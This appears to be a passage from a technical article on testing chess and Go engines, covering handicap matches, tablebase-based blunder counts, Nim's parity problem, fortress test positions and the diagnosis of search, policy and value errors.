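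The statistics support his caution. If two players were equal, each would have a 50% chance of winning at least two of three games. A player with only a 25% chance in each game would still do so about one time in six. An exact 95% interval for Shin's winning rate runs from 9% to 99%, so the series rules out little more than a wildly wrong handicap. Earlier evidence favoured KataGo, which had won almost all its practice games against professionals at two stones and had beaten some who took four. Shin had never beaten such a strong program in practice with two stones, according to International Business Times Australia's *Go World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Shocks AI KataGo With 4.5-Point Win*. He may have improved through preparation, or he may have played unusually well in the two games he won.

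The margins contain more information than the results, but they are hard to interpret. If we take Shin's starting lead as 18.5 points, KataGo gained about 47 points in the first game, 14 in the second and 7 in the third. The average is about 23, more than the handicap, even though KataGo lost the series. But most of that comes from Shin's collapse in the first game, and neither side was only trying to maximise points. At move 160 of the second game, Shin cut off some of KataGo's stones and raised his lead from six points to eight, but his estimated winning chance fell from 99% to 98% because the position had become more complicated. A player protecting a lead often does the opposite and gives up points for safety.

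### Leela at rook odds and queen for knight

Leela has played far more handicap games, including over a million on Lichess by December 2025. Most were casual, but 19 strong players met at a chess club in Jerusalem on 29 November 2025 to play Leela at the slow time limit of 90 minutes plus 30 seconds a move, with prize money for wins and draws. Leela moved at blitz speed, mostly on one home computer, and played up to 12 games at once.

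In the 31 games at rook odds, Leela won 18, drew 8 and lost 5, a score of 71%. The opponents' average rating was 2166, and a 71% score corresponds to a rating 155 points higher, which gives Leela a *performance rating* of 2321. Sampling error alone makes the plausible range roughly 2220 to 2460. The true figure may be towards the top of this range or above it, since 12 of the 17 opponents were aged 12 to 23, and young players' ratings often lag behind their strength.

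Leela's performance was higher against the titled players, at 2417. In a sample this small the difference could be chance, but the Leela Chess Zero project reports the same pattern across its odds programs and attributes it to their settings. The program is configured for an opponent strong enough to score 50% at the given odds, so it often allows an early draw by repetition when the opening goes badly. Weaker players take the draw, while stronger ones play on and sometimes lose.

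Time limits have a much larger effect. In 59 blitz games at rook odds, mostly at three minutes plus two seconds a move, Leela achieved a performance rating of 2909 against grandmasters from the world's top 50. That is almost 600 points above the Jerusalem figure. Some of the difference may come from the opponents, who averaged 2714 in the blitz games. If Leela's performance rises with the strength of the opposition, the comparison overstates the effect of the time limit.

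In early 2026 Kaufman offered $300 to the first strong titled player to come out ahead over 30 consecutive blitz games in which Leela started without its queen and its opponent without a knight. At three minutes a game, Leela scored over 86% across 300 games against international masters and a grandmaster. Kaufman then allowed an extra second per move. Beating Leela took more than 70 moves on average, so this gave players over a minute more in a typical win. According to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026), Leela's performance rating was over a hundred points higher at the faster time limits, though most players had also had some practice by the time they played the slower games.

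Jeffery Xiong, a grandmaster rated over 2700 at blitz, won the prize with a total score of 20–14, despite losing more games than he won on the first day. A prize for the first success favours lucky runs, because many people can make many attempts. Xiong said it helped that he had played fast games against the version that starts without its queen, so his score partly measures familiarity with this opponent. In March 2026 the Leela team set a new challenge at two-knight odds, again at three minutes a game but without the extra second.

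Results at two handicaps allow an estimate of the handicap that would make the score even. *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (Kaufman, 2025) reports that Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best blitz players, lost to Leela in 2025 by 14–2 at knight odds and by 9.5–4.5 at rook odds. These scores put Leela 338 and 130 rating points ahead. On the scale where a knight is 3 and a rook is 4, one extra unit of handicap reduced Leela's lead by about 208 points, so the score should be even at about 4.6, between rook odds (4) and queen-for-knight odds (5). Xiong's narrow win is consistent with this, but the estimate is rough because Nakamura had White in eight of the 14 rook games and Leela ran on faster hardware for them.

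### Strength or skill at causing mistakes

Leela plays these matches in a different version from the one that plays other engines. The first odds versions used *contempt*, a setting that makes the program treat its opponent as weaker and so look for sharper play (Sadler, *setting up wdl contempt for leela in nibbler*). The developers then trained separate networks for odds games, which *One million games by LeelaOddsBots* describes as much stronger than contempt alone. In the training games, Leela played a knight down against an engine that imitated strong human play, according to *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (Marcogio9, 2024). For the Benjamin match, *leela vs gm joel benjamin* (Naphth, 2025) reports that Kaufman chose the opening moves partly by how well they had worked against people.

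This tuning matters because an ordinary search is badly suited to a lost position. As the visits build up, the search concentrates on the opponent's best replies, and a trap that a perfect opponent would avoid looks worthless. Joshi (2025), in *Search-contempt*, changes only how the search treats the opponent's moves. The first few visits to a position where the opponent is to move work normally. After a set number N, the program freezes the share of visits that each reply has received and picks later replies at random in those proportions:

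P(s, a) = N(s, a) / N,

where N(s, a) is the number of visits that reply a had received at the moment of freezing. Suppose the freeze comes after ten visits, six of which went to a natural reply that turns out to lose. The search will go on treating that reply as 60% likely however clearly it finds the refutation, and so the trap keeps its value.

Joshi tested both kinds of search at queen odds against a fixed opponent:

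| Visits per move | Wins with ordinary search | Wins with search-contempt |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23% | 37% |
| 800 | 35% | 58% |
| 20,000 | 25% | 82% |

With ordinary search, increasing the visits from 800 to 20,000 worsened the results. More search usually makes a program stronger in even games, so its handicap score can fall while its even-game strength rises. If the percentages are treated as scores, the gap between the two methods at 20,000 visits is nearly 450 Elo points. The change can also weaken a program in ordinary chess. Joshi found that freezing the replies very early led to more decisive games, because both sides gave weight to moves that are good only against a weak opponent.

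Kaufman disputes that the odds networks merely trick people. He argues that a player who is behind should avoid even trades against any opponent, because being behind by 9 to 8 is better than being behind by 5 to 4. In his team's tests, the odds versions did far better than ordinary engines when giving odds to programs trained on human games. He expects a smaller but still clear advantage against traditional engines. If so, part of the skill is general. But programs trained on human games probably make human mistakes too, so those tests can't measure how large that part is. Testing the odds networks against traditional engines weak enough to make an even match would be more informative.

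A handicap result therefore measures how well one version of a program, with specific settings, recovers from a bad start against one kind of opponent. It is reasonable to conclude from the Jerusalem result that a program that can give a master a rook is far stronger than the master, but nobody has established how to convert a rook handicap into a rating for even games.

### What a handicap reveals about errors

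If a two-stone start is a theoretical win for Black, as all the estimates suggest, then Shin must have blundered in the game he lost. His two wins do not show that KataGo blundered, because no move in a lost position counts as a blunder and Shin apparently never let KataGo catch up in those games. The same is true of the five human wins in Jerusalem. A program's loss when giving a handicap is much weaker evidence of a flaw than AlphaGo's loss to Lee Sedol was.

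Handicap games can still suggest biases. Shin thought that KataGo's weakness might be that it is too perfect, since it takes no desperate risks even when it is behind. An ordinary search would produce this behaviour for the reason Joshi gives. KataGo's developers had tried to counter it years earlier. *KataGo new run*, a January 2020 post by lightvector, describes adding some self-play games in which one side searches more deeply but starts at a disadvantage. The network's input indicates which side it is playing, and it learns to be more aggressive with the deeper search and more solid with the shallower one. If Shin's description is right, either this small amount of training was not enough or the settings in Seoul did not bring out the aggression.

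Comparing handicaps of similar size can also reveal weaknesses that come from a program's training. Leela Chess Zero's estimates put two rooks at about the same value as a queen, yet Leela does much better when it starts without its queen than without its rooks. Its developers have trained a network for queen odds but not for two-rook odds, and they think a network for two-rook odds might close the gap. The weakness therefore seems to come from the training distribution, meaning the kinds of position that were common in its training. The comparison is only suggestive, because the disadvantage of losing both rooks may not equal the sum of the disadvantages of losing each one.

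Pablo Ignacio Restrepo, an amateur with a Lichess rating of about 2080, drew five of 14 blitz games against Leela at rook odds. In the drawn games that he posted, he blocked the position and repeated moves until Leela ran out of ways to make progress. A draw is a good result for a side that is a rook down, so these games do not prove that Leela blundered. But they suggest that it may handle blocked positions badly, which an evaluator could test with equal material. Any bias found in handicap games needs to be tested without a handicap, because a program may misjudge nine-stone or queenless positions only because it has rarely seen them, and still play well in normal games.

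### Handicaps between programs

Two programs can start from a normal position with unequal thinking time, which keeps the game closer to what they were trained for. In *The 100:1 Time Odds Massacre*, Kovaci gave the older chess engine Houdini 6 fifteen minutes a game plus ten seconds a move, and gave Stockfish 18, a leading modern engine, a hundredth of that. Stockfish also had less memory, but it won the 100-game match by 65.5 to 34.5, a lead of about 110 Elo points. To estimate the gap at equal times, we would need to know how much a hundredfold increase in time strengthens these engines. Playing each against a copy of itself at the same odds would give a rough figure. Such matches also show how much a program's strength depends on search, although they cannot expose a mistake that the program makes at both speeds.

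The best chess engines also draw most of their games against each other. When Joshi ran Leela against itself with ordinary search and 1,000 visits a move, both sides tended to trade pieces quickly and reach a drawn endgame. Engine tournaments therefore start many games from openings that favour one side and have each engine play both colours from the same position.

The best openings for comparing two engines are close to the boundary between a draw and a win. Suppose that from an even opening, engine A wins 2% of its games with White, engine B wins 1% of its games with White, and the rest are draws. If each engine plays White once per pair of games, it would take about 1,200 pairs for A's expected lead to reach two standard errors. Now suppose the opening favours White so much that A wins 60% of its games with White and B wins 40%, and the rest are still draws. About 50 pairs would then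 be enough. If the opening is too lopsided, White always wins, so every pair ends 1–1 and gives no information about which engine is stronger.

That boundary is hard to measure. *Opening Rankings from Engine Self-Play Are Less Certain Than They Look* (2026) lists sampling error, draws and the strength of the players as sources of uncertainty. Small details of the set-up also matter. In that study, the engine received no move history, so it could not detect repetitions, and games that reached 150 moves a side counted as draws. The choice of openings also affects the final score, so results from tournaments with different openings are not directly comparable.

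Paired games can prove that an engine erred even if nobody knows the value of the opening. With perfect play, an engine would score at least the opening's value with White and at least the rest of the point with Black, for a total of at least one point out of two. An engine that scores less than one point from a pair must therefore have blundered in at least one of the games. *TCEC S29 Superfinal* (2026) reports that the 2026 final of the Top Chess Engine Championship, between Stockfish and a newer engine called Reckless, ended 59–41. If all 100 games formed such pairs, perfect play would have guaranteed 50 points, so the loser must have blundered in at least nine pairs. The calculation gives no minimum for the winner, which may have made mistakes that its opponent didn't exploit.

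## Comparing play with positions whose answers are known

A pair of games can prove that an engine blundered without showing which move was the blunder. To find the move, an evaluator needs the game-theoretic value of the position before and after it. These values are unknown for most of chess and Go, and according to University of Alberta slides on testing game engines (2024), there is no general way to estimate how close an engine is to perfect play. But exact values are known for many chess endgames, some Go endgames and several simpler games, and there the evaluator can mark each move right or wrong.

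### Working backwards from finished games

In chess, these values come from a tablebase, a database that gives the exact result of every position with few enough pieces. Its builders use retrograde analysis, which works backward from finished games. The computer lists every position with a given set of pieces and marks checkmates as lost for the player to move and stalemates as draws. It then marks a position as won if some move leads to a position lost for the opponent, and as lost if every move leads to a position won for the opponent. It repeats this step until it can mark no more positions. Neither side can force a win in the positions that remain, so they are draws.

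Captures lead to positions with fewer pieces, so the builders need the smaller tables first. They also need a table for every piece a pawn might become. Lichess' *Op1* explains that leaving out the rare promotions to a rook, bishop or knight would make some values wrong.

Tablebases now cover every ending with up to seven pieces, counting the kings. In *7-piece Syzygy tablebases are complete*, revoof reports that Bojun Guo and Ronald de Man completed the first free set. Lichess has since added the eight-piece positions, except some very lopsided ones, in which a white and a black pawn block each other's path to promotion. These make up only 1.3% of the 3.8 × 10^16 legal eight-piece positions but about half of the eight-piece endings that people reach in practice. A full eight-piece set is not expected soon. In the forum thread *Tablebase suggestion* (Nordlandia and syzygy, 2026), syzygy estimates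 that the largest tables without pawns would need at least 37 terabytes of shared memory at one byte per position.

In Connect Four, players drop discs into an upright grid of seven columns and six rows and try to line up four. *Strongly Solving 7 × 6 Connect-Four on Consumer Grade Hardware* (Böck, 2025) works backwards from full boards to the empty one to produce a *strong* solution, which gives the value of every position that legal play can reach. A *weak* solution only gives a strategy that secures the right result from the starting position. Checkers and standard Othello have only weak solutions. *Othello is Solved* (2023) presents the one for Othello and names checkers as the previous grand challenge to be solved. A weak solution is less useful to an evaluator, because a program that departs from the solution's lines soon reaches positions without stored values. *Semi-Strongly solved*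 (2024) proposes a level between weak and strong and applies it to Othello on a 6-by-6 board.

*Analysing KataGo* (Husna and Müller, 2025) explains that exact solvers for Go can handle only small boards and endgames in which safe stones separate the areas still in dispute. For these endgames, the solver analyses each area separately and then works out the best order of play across all of them, so it can solve ones more than 60 moves long.

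### Counting blunders

The evaluator chooses a class of positions, such as rook against pawn, and takes all of them or a random sample. Positions where every legal move has the same result can't reveal a blunder, so the evaluator removes them. The program then picks a move in each remaining position with a fixed number of visits and without a tablebase of its own. The evaluator counts the blunders and reports them by class and by number of visits.

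A program's move can differ from the one the tablebase ranks first without being an error. Suppose White can force mate in 9 moves with a rook move or in 14 with a king move, while every other move draws or loses. The tablebase ranks the rook move first, but if the program plays the king move, the position is still won. Suppose that over 1,000 won positions the program plays the fastest win in 700, a slower win in 294, and a move that throws the win away in 6. It differs from the tablebase's top-ranked move in 30% of positions but makes an error in only 0.6%.

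Slow wins matter when a rule limits the length of the game. In chess, a player can claim a draw after 50 moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move. If the program keeps choosing moves that leave it 14 moves from mate, a table that ignores this rule still counts each one as winning. But after 37 such moves only 13 remain before the draw can be claimed, too few to reach mate. Lichess describes a distance measure, used in the seven-piece tables, that takes the rule into account.

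Solvers for different games also return different kinds of answer. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play* (2026) tests programs against a Hex solver that gives only the winner and a Connect Four solver that also gives the distance to the end. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (Kong, Ram and Yu, 2026) used the same Connect Four solver to grade a program trained by AlphaZero's methods, which matched the solver's best move 78.5% of the time. The solver scores an immediate win with m discs on the board as (43 − m)/2, rounded down, so with 12 discs down, winning at once scores 15 and winning a turn later scores 14. Both moves win, but only the first counts as a match, so the program blundered in at most 21.5% of its moves, and probably in fewer. It did make some blunders, because in a sample game the solver's score kept moving between winning, drawn and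 losing.

### Leela in small endgames

Haque, Wei and Müller (2022), in *On the Road to Perfection*, tested Leela Chess Zero on three endings with three pieces and six with four, counting the kings. For each ending, they used every legal position where the choice of move could change the result, counting mirror images once. They compared a barely trained network with the strongest one available in May 2021, and ran the search on a single processor thread to keep its choices consistent. Haque (2021), the thesis behind the paper, gives the strong network's blunders at each search budget.

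| Ending | Positions | Network alone | 400 visits | 800 visits | 1,600 visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queen v queen | 2,055,004 | 3,075 | 36 | 24 | 6 |
| Queen v rook | 1,579,833 | 4,011 | 46 | 18 | 1 |
| Rook v rook | 2,429,734 | 252 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Pawn v pawn | 4,733,080 | 20,884 | 423 | 129 | 52 |
| Pawn v queen | 4,320,585 | 6,132 | 13 | 5 | 4 |
| Pawn v rook | 5,514,997 | 13,227 | 196 | 73 | 26 |

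Across all six endings, the strong network blundered in about 0.23% of positions without search and 0.00043% with 1,600 visits. The barely trained network blundered in 10% without search and 0.39% with 1,600 visits. The strong network without search blundered less often than the barely trained network with it, so in these endings training helped more than search.

With 400 visits, the strong network made no mistakes in the three-piece endings or in rook against rook. The test covered every relevant position, so it proves the result, but only for this network at these settings and ignoring the 50-move rule. Exhaustive tests take a lot of computing time. The queen against queen ending alone took 30 days of computing for the four search budgets.

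At 1,600 visits, 78 of the 89 remaining errors were in pawn against pawn or pawn against rook. Without search, the network also blundered in 2% of the drawn positions in queen against rook, which are rare, compared with 0.15% of the won positions in the same ending. More generally, it erred most at distances from mate that few positions share, even when those distances were short. Haque and colleagues did not count how often such positions came up in training, so rarity is only a plausible cause. In queen against rook, a search of 400 visits corrected all the errors at short distances from mate and left only some of those far from mate.

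In one pawn-against-rook position, two king moves win and a third only draws. The value network rated the drawing move at 0.91, where 1 is a certain win, and the better of the winning moves at 0.85. The search preferred the drawing move until about 12,000 visits, so more search corrects the error, but 1,600 visits are not enough.

Search can also replace a correct first choice with a worse move. In another position, the policy network ranked the winning move first, but the search switched to a drawing move and did not settle on the winning move until 2,700 visits. Because the policy network has less influence as visits increase, wrong value estimates near the start of the tree can lead the search to the wrong move until it reaches positions that the network evaluates correctly.

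*Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero* (Sadmine, Husna and Müller, 2023) extended the test to five pieces, using random samples of 1%, and added Stockfish. Without search, both engines did worst with bishop and knight against pawn, where Stockfish blundered in 7.5% of drawn positions and Leela in 3.6%. The study set both engines to a rating of 2850, so these blunder rates don't describe them at full strength.

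Stockfish also seems to have a bias in the same data. It blundered in only 0.26% of won positions with queen and rook against pawn, but 87% of those blunders came when the pawn was under attack. Based on the study's counts, its error rate was about 0.39% when the pawn was under attack and 0.08% when it was safe. This is odd because human players rarely miss the chance to take the last pawn. Attacks on the pawn had no such effect in the other endings, so an evaluator would want to examine these positions more closely before settling on an explanation.

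### KataGo in exact Go endgames

More search did not reliably help KataGo in Go endgames, which is a reason not to treat a deeper search as equivalent to an exact answer. Husna and Müller gave it 22 problems from a textbook on the mathematics of Go, in each of which White can win by half a point. A strong network without search found a winning move in 58% of them, and 100 visits raised this to 74%. As they doubled the visits ten times, to 102,400, the success rate rose at first and later fell. In one problem with a single winning move, almost all the visits after the first 25,600 went to a losing move.

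They also had KataGo play the exact solver from easier positions of this kind. With 500 visits a move, KataGo kept the win in 90.8% of the games in one set and in every game in another. It did worst where several long corridors of empty points had nearly equal values, and there it often chose a simple capture worth slightly less. These puzzles are much more finely balanced than most real endgames, in which the leader can usually lose half a point and still win.

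Husna and Müller mention a similar result in Awari, a game of sowing and capturing seeds. After researchers solved the game, two leading programs that people had assumed were almost perfect turned out to play correct moves only 82% and 87% of the time.

### Nim and the parity problem

In Nim, a formula takes the place of a database. Players take turns removing any number of counters from one heap, and whoever takes the last counter wins. The formula uses the *nim-sum* of the heap sizes. When the sizes are written in binary, the nim-sum has a 1 in each column with an odd number of 1s and a 0 in every other column. If the nim-sum is zero, the player to move will lose against correct play. Otherwise, that player can win by making a move that brings the nim-sum to zero.

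In Nim, heaps of 1, 3, 5, 5 and 9 are 0001, 0011, 0101, 0101 and 1001 in binary. The columns contain one, two, one and five 1s, so the nim-sum is 1011. Cutting the last heap from 9 to 2 makes every count even, and it is the only winning move.

In *Impartial Games*, Zhou and Riis (2022) trained a program to play Nim using AlphaZero's methods. In the position above, its policy network gave a 97.4% probability to cutting the 9 to 1, which loses. The search missed the winning move even after more than four million simulations. The published percentages imply that this move had received about one visit after 65,536 simulations and nine by the end. Yet the whole game, which starts from heaps of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, has only 3,840 positions, and a simple program could work backwards through all of them almost instantly.

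The difficulty grew quickly with the number of heaps. The value network learned to tell won from lost positions with about 90% accuracy for five heaps and a little over 60% for six. For seven heaps its accuracy was close to 50%, no better than guessing, and the policy network's choices were close to random. The program's Elo rating against its own earlier versions still rose during much of the training.

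Zhou and Riis attribute this to parity, which is whether a number is odd or even. Suppose a position has one heap of two counters and many heaps of one. The winning move is to take both counters from the larger heap if the number of single counters is even, and one if it is odd. Someone who can see all but one of the single counters can only guess which move wins. In Go or chess, by contrast, seeing most of the board usually gives a good idea of who is ahead. Neural networks learn by building on features that partly predict the answer, and a partial count of the heaps doesn't predict it at all.

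Self-play makes the problem worse, because the value network learns from the results of games that contain blunders. Kong and colleagues found that in Connect Four, the player to move went on to win in 14% of the positions that were lost under perfect play. When the networks learn from such results, they guide the search badly, which produces more bad games to learn from.

Two control experiments support the parity explanation. When Zhou and Riis replaced the networks with lookup tables in five-heap Nim, policy accuracy roughly doubled to about 80%, although value accuracy hardly changed. They then let each player take counters only from certain heaps, so that the strategy no longer depended on parity. Within ten rounds of training, the program had learned to play this version well. But they used one small type of network and at most 100 simulations per move in training, and they acknowledge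 that they did not try every design. The results therefore show only that this kind of learning can fail badly at a simple game.

The same paper distinguishes a *champion*, which gets the best possible result from the normal starting position, from an *expert*, which plays correctly in every position. If the game starts with one heap of two and 100 single counters, a program can become a champion by memorising that it should first take both counters from the larger heap, because it can't go wrong after that, but it needs the parity rule to be an expert.

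In *Mastering NIM and Impartial Games with Weak Neural Networks*, Riis (2024) proves that networks with a fixed number of layers and fixed numerical precision can't compute parity for inputs of every length, and argues that a search of reasonable size doesn't overcome this limitation. The result concerns ever larger games, so it doesn't rule out success on any particular board. As a remedy, he proposes also showing the network the previous position. If the nim-sum was zero before the opponent moved, the current nim-sum can be computed from just the heap that changed.

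Riis tested the idea on a million examples with 20 heaps. Networks given only the current position found a winning move about 8% of the time, while those also given the previous one eventually exceeded 99.9%. But every example came from a position whose nim-sum had been zero one move earlier, which is exactly when the shortcut works, so the near-perfect score was little evidence of how well the networks would play from other positions. In games played without search from random positions, the networks given two positions won only 59.6% against those given one, although this figure includes versions from early in training.

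Kong and colleagues tried the remedy in Chomp, which like Nim is an *impartial* game: both players always have the same moves available. Players remove blocks of squares from a grid, and whoever takes the poisoned corner loses. On a 9-by-10 board, the ordinary program found a winning move 61% of the time when one existed. Adding recent positions lowered this to 48%, perhaps because one move in Chomp can change a large part of the board.

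Training on some of the solver's correct moves helped much more. The program then played 60 complete games on a 10-by-11 board without a mistake. In Zhou and Riis's terms, it had become a champion at self-play but not an expert, because it chose correctly in only 29 of 35 winning positions reached by random moves.

### From solved positions to the full game

Skill in solved positions need not predict skill in the full game, because the positions with exact answers are those that are small or have a convenient mathematical structure. In a four-piece chess ending, the program's search may reach checkmate, which it can rarely do in a middlegame, so a low error rate in endings may greatly overstate how well the program plays the rest of chess. Results in endings can also understate its skill, because a program that usually wins long before only four pieces remain may have had little practice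 with such endings, and many legal positions would never occur in a sensible game.

Sampling positions from real games deals with the last problem. *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (2016) used tablebases to grade people's moves in positions with up to six pieces, taken from millions of recorded games. An evaluator could do the same with a program's own games and compare the error rate with the rate over all legal positions. If the program errs often over all legal positions but hardly ever in its own games, the weakness is real, but opponents may have trouble reaching the positions that expose it.

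A proven blunder in a chess ending refutes the claim that a program plays chess perfectly from every position, because the ending is part of the game. It does not show that anyone can beat the program from the starting position, since the program may never allow that ending to arise. A blunder in Nim is less direct evidence about a Go program. It shows that a training method can leave a certain kind of gap, and the evaluator must then check whether the Go program has a similar one.

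A test that finds no errors supports only a narrow conclusion. At 1,600 visits, Leela blundered in 26 of about 5.5 million positions with pawn against rook. A random 1% sample, about 55,000 positions, would have a 77% chance of including none of those 26. Finding no errors in that sample would show, with 95% confidence, that the error rate in this ending is below roughly one in 18,000 positions. Errors could still exist, and the result would give no error rate for rook endings with more pawns, where Leela may have different weaknesses.

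## Building positions to test a suspected weakness

Exact databases of chess positions stop at eight pieces, and most of a game is played with many more. But someone who would lose every game to a program can still prove the result of a position with more pieces if they choose the position. Playing the program means answering whatever it does for a hundred moves or more, while a composer needs only one position, can spend months on it, and can pick a type that makes the proof short.

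*Diversifying AI* (Zahavy, Veeriah et al., 2023), a Google DeepMind study, gives a simple example. Black has a king on f8 and pawns on g7, f6 and e5. White has a king, three pawns that block Black's, and four bishops that all move on light squares. The black pawns stand on dark squares, so the bishops can never attack them, and the white king can't break through alone. Black can therefore draw by moving the king back and forth. Players call this a *fortress*, a position the weaker side can hold indefinitely despite being far behind. Looking further ahead does little to help a program recognize the fortress, because White is still four bishops up at the end of almost every line.

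### From a suspicion to a test

The evaluator starts with a hypothesis that could turn out to be false. "The program is bad at blocked positions" is too vague, but "the program overrates extra pieces that cannot get out" predicts particular errors. The evaluator then builds a position where the hypothesis predicts a wrong answer and a person can prove the right one. Next, the evaluator varies the position, making some changes that preserve the result and some that reverse it. Finally, the program analyses every version with increasing amounts of search, and the evaluator records how much search it takes for the answer to become right and stay right.

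Zahavy and colleagues built many of their tests around a position by the mathematical physicist Roger Penrose. Black has a queen, two rooks, three bishops and five pawns, and White has only four pawns besides the king. But Black's queen and rooks are stuck behind the pawns, and all three bishops move on dark squares. White draws by moving the king from one light square to another, and loses with any other move, including capturing a rook.

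Zahavy and colleagues annotated slightly different versions of this position with the help of a web version of Stockfish, which was not at full strength. It recognised the draw when Black had one bishop but not when Black had two. It also recognised the draw when Black had one bishop and three extra pawns, but not with a fourth. The researchers suggest that the engine goes wrong beyond a certain material advantage. That can't be the whole explanation, because three pawns are usually counted as equal to a bishop, yet the engine recognised the draw with three extra pawns and not with a second bishop.

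The proof needs checking too. In 1987, the English grandmaster James Plaskett made an endgame puzzle famous by showing it to a room of grandmasters, where only Mikhail Tal solved it. Its composer had intended a forced checkmate in 14 moves. Maharaj, Polson and Turk (2021) note in *Chess AI* that Black can escape the mate, although White still wins, and that moving one knight fixes the puzzle.

In Go, computers can supply some of the proofs. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (Shih, Wu and colleagues, 2025) examines programs that prove whether a group can live. When Black plays far away and the solver finds a way for White's group to live, it records the points on which that result depends. Any other black move outside this zone fails for the same reason, so the solver only has to examine black moves inside it. With five minutes for each problem,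 the better solver proved 83 of 106 problems from a dictionary by the professional Cho Chikun. In one of them, the solvers found a second correct first move where the book gives only one, so an evaluator who marked answers by the book would have counted a correct move as an error.

### The Penrose set

Zahavy and colleagues collected 53 fortresses, Penrose positions and variations of them. A program solves one if its estimate after search is within 0.25 of the true value, where a win counts 1, a draw 0.5 and a loss 0. They tested several engines, including Crystal, a version of Stockfish with added code for detecting fortresses. The AlphaZero programs used 1 million and 100 million simulations, which the researchers treat as equivalent to the other engines' two time limits.

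| Program | 2 minutes | 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Stockfish 8 | 30% | 32% |
| Stockfish 15 | 42% | 57% |
| Crystal 4.1 | 54% | 58% |
| AlphaZero | 41% | 45% |
| Diversified AlphaZero team | 42% | 50% |

A program that called every position a draw would outscore every engine in the table, because at least 38 of the 53 positions (72%) are draws. A good test set needs enough wins and losses that look like the draws to make that strategy fail. This set includes a few, such as a version of the Penrose position in which White can force mate in five but Stockfish's evaluation favours Black.

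To find out whether AlphaZero failed because of its design or because of the positions it had seen in training, the researchers used a version with much less training, which solved only 4% of the set. They then let it start half its self-play games from the test positions, without giving it the answers, and it solved 96%. So the design can represent the right evaluations. When they trained it on 36 positions and tested it on 17 others chosen at random, it solved 88%. But when the 17 test positions were the original Penrose position and all its relatives, it solved only two (12%), whereas calling every position a draw would have solved 15. The program had apparently learned particular families of fortress and not the general idea.

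The same study asked whether a more varied group of players would have fewer blind spots. It trained ten AlphaZero players in one network, with an extra input to say which player was moving. One player was rewarded only for winning. The others also received a bonus for placing their pieces differently from their most similar teammate. Let ψ be a list of how often a player has each piece on each square, ψ′ the teammate's list, and D the distance between the two. For a move that produces the piece placement φ, the bonus is

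(1 − (D/ℓ)³) · φ·(ψ − ψ′).

While D is below the target distance ℓ, the bonus rewards placements that are more typical of this player than of the teammate. Above ℓ, the bonus changes sign and penalizes them, which stops the players from sacrificing everything else to become different.

At 100 million simulations, at least one of the ten players solved 55% of the Penrose set, against 45% for ordinary AlphaZero. However, someone who doesn't know the answer has to choose which player to trust, and a rule based on the players' search results scored 50%, no better than the player trained only to win. But on 200 hard puzzles collected by computer chess enthusiasts, the same rule scored 78%, against 66% for ordinary AlphaZero. Ten attempts should solve more puzzles than one anyway, so the researchers also compared the team with repeated attempts by its best single player on a set of Lichess puzzles,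 and the varied team solved more. At least some failures therefore depend on a particular player's experience and are not shared by every player trained by the same method.

### Three causes of failure

A program that combines a policy network, a value network and search can fail because it searched too little, because the policy network never proposed the right move, or because the value estimate is wrong. These causes need different fixes, and an evaluator can often tell them apart by adding search and by making the right moves on the program's behalf.

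If a program gets a position wrong because it hasn't searched enough, its answer will become correct at some search budget and stay correct at larger ones. Maharaj and colleagues gave Plaskett's original puzzle to Stockfish 14. After 77 seconds, at a nominal depth of 30 half-moves, the engine put Black ahead by 2.84 pawns, and the winning move was not among its top five. After 18 minutes, at depth 39, it put White ahead by 3.99 pawns if White played the winning move, and behind after any other move. Stockfish searches unpromising moves less deeply, even though it has no policy network, and the solution includes a knight sacrifice that looks bad for a long time.

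When the policy network is at fault, the program barely searches the right move but evaluates it correctly once somebody plays it. Leela Chess Zero failed to solve the corrected puzzle after searching 60 million positions. Its policy network gave the winning knight check a probability of 7.4%, and 92.5% of the search went to a different knight move. Once the researchers played the check, Leela found the forced mate after 5.5 million positions. The failure was also partly due to too little search, since Leela had already searched about 4.4 million positions after the check and might have solved the puzzle with a moderately longer search.

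A wrong value estimate can persist even after the right moves have been played, and more search may do little to correct it. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and Chalmers, 2024) describes a tournament game in which Leela reached a fortress from a lost position and drew. After searching 11 billion positions, Stockfish still evaluated its position as seven pawns ahead. Its evaluation stayed above three pawns, equivalent to a winning chance of over 99%, for more than 100 moves. Without search, a network that Monroe and Chalmers trained gave the only drawing move a probability of 92.8% and put the chance of a draw at 76%. They chose the game to show their network's strengths, so it can't be used to estimate how often such a network recognises fortresses.

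Monroe and Chalmers's network is a transformer, which can relate any two squares of the board directly. In another game, Leela trapped a white rook with a pawn move that depended on White having a pawn on b2. The transformer gave this move a probability of 37%. When Monroe and Chalmers removed the b2 pawn, so that the trap no longer worked, the probability fell to about 5%. This drop is good evidence that the network preferred the move because of the trap and not because of something else in the position.

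These results come from Stockfish 15 and from games played by 2024, and Stockfish has since reached version 18. An evaluator has to run the positions again to learn how a current engine handles them. The evidence that fortresses are difficult for engines in general is stronger than the evidence about any one version.

The causes can also occur together. According to Zahavy and colleagues, the grandmaster Hedinn Steingrimsson tested versions of Leela on fortresses and found that it sometimes barely explored the right move, and at other times played it without evaluating the position correctly. In Zahavy and colleagues' own tests, the lightly trained AlphaZero's value network evaluated one Penrose position as a win for White, and search corrected this to a draw. The network also predicted a win in the original Penrose position, but search changed this to an equally wrong prediction of a loss.

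A program can evaluate a position wrongly without blundering. When it has the extra bishops in a fortress, it can evaluate the position as winning and still make only moves that keep the draw. The error does harm when the program gives up a real win to reach the fortress, or takes risks trying to break it. Scores on the Penrose set measure the accuracy of evaluations, so they are not blunder rates.

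### Ladders

Ladders in Go are a good test of whether a network can connect distant parts of the board. The attacker leaves a group with one liberty, the defender extends to gain a second, and the attacker reduces the group to one again. This repeats in a diagonal zigzag across the board. If the ladder reaches the edge, the group dies. If it meets a stone of the defender's colour, the group usually escapes and leaves the attacker with many weaknesses. Each move is nearly forced, so a person can prove the result by playing it out, and moving one distant stone can reverse it.

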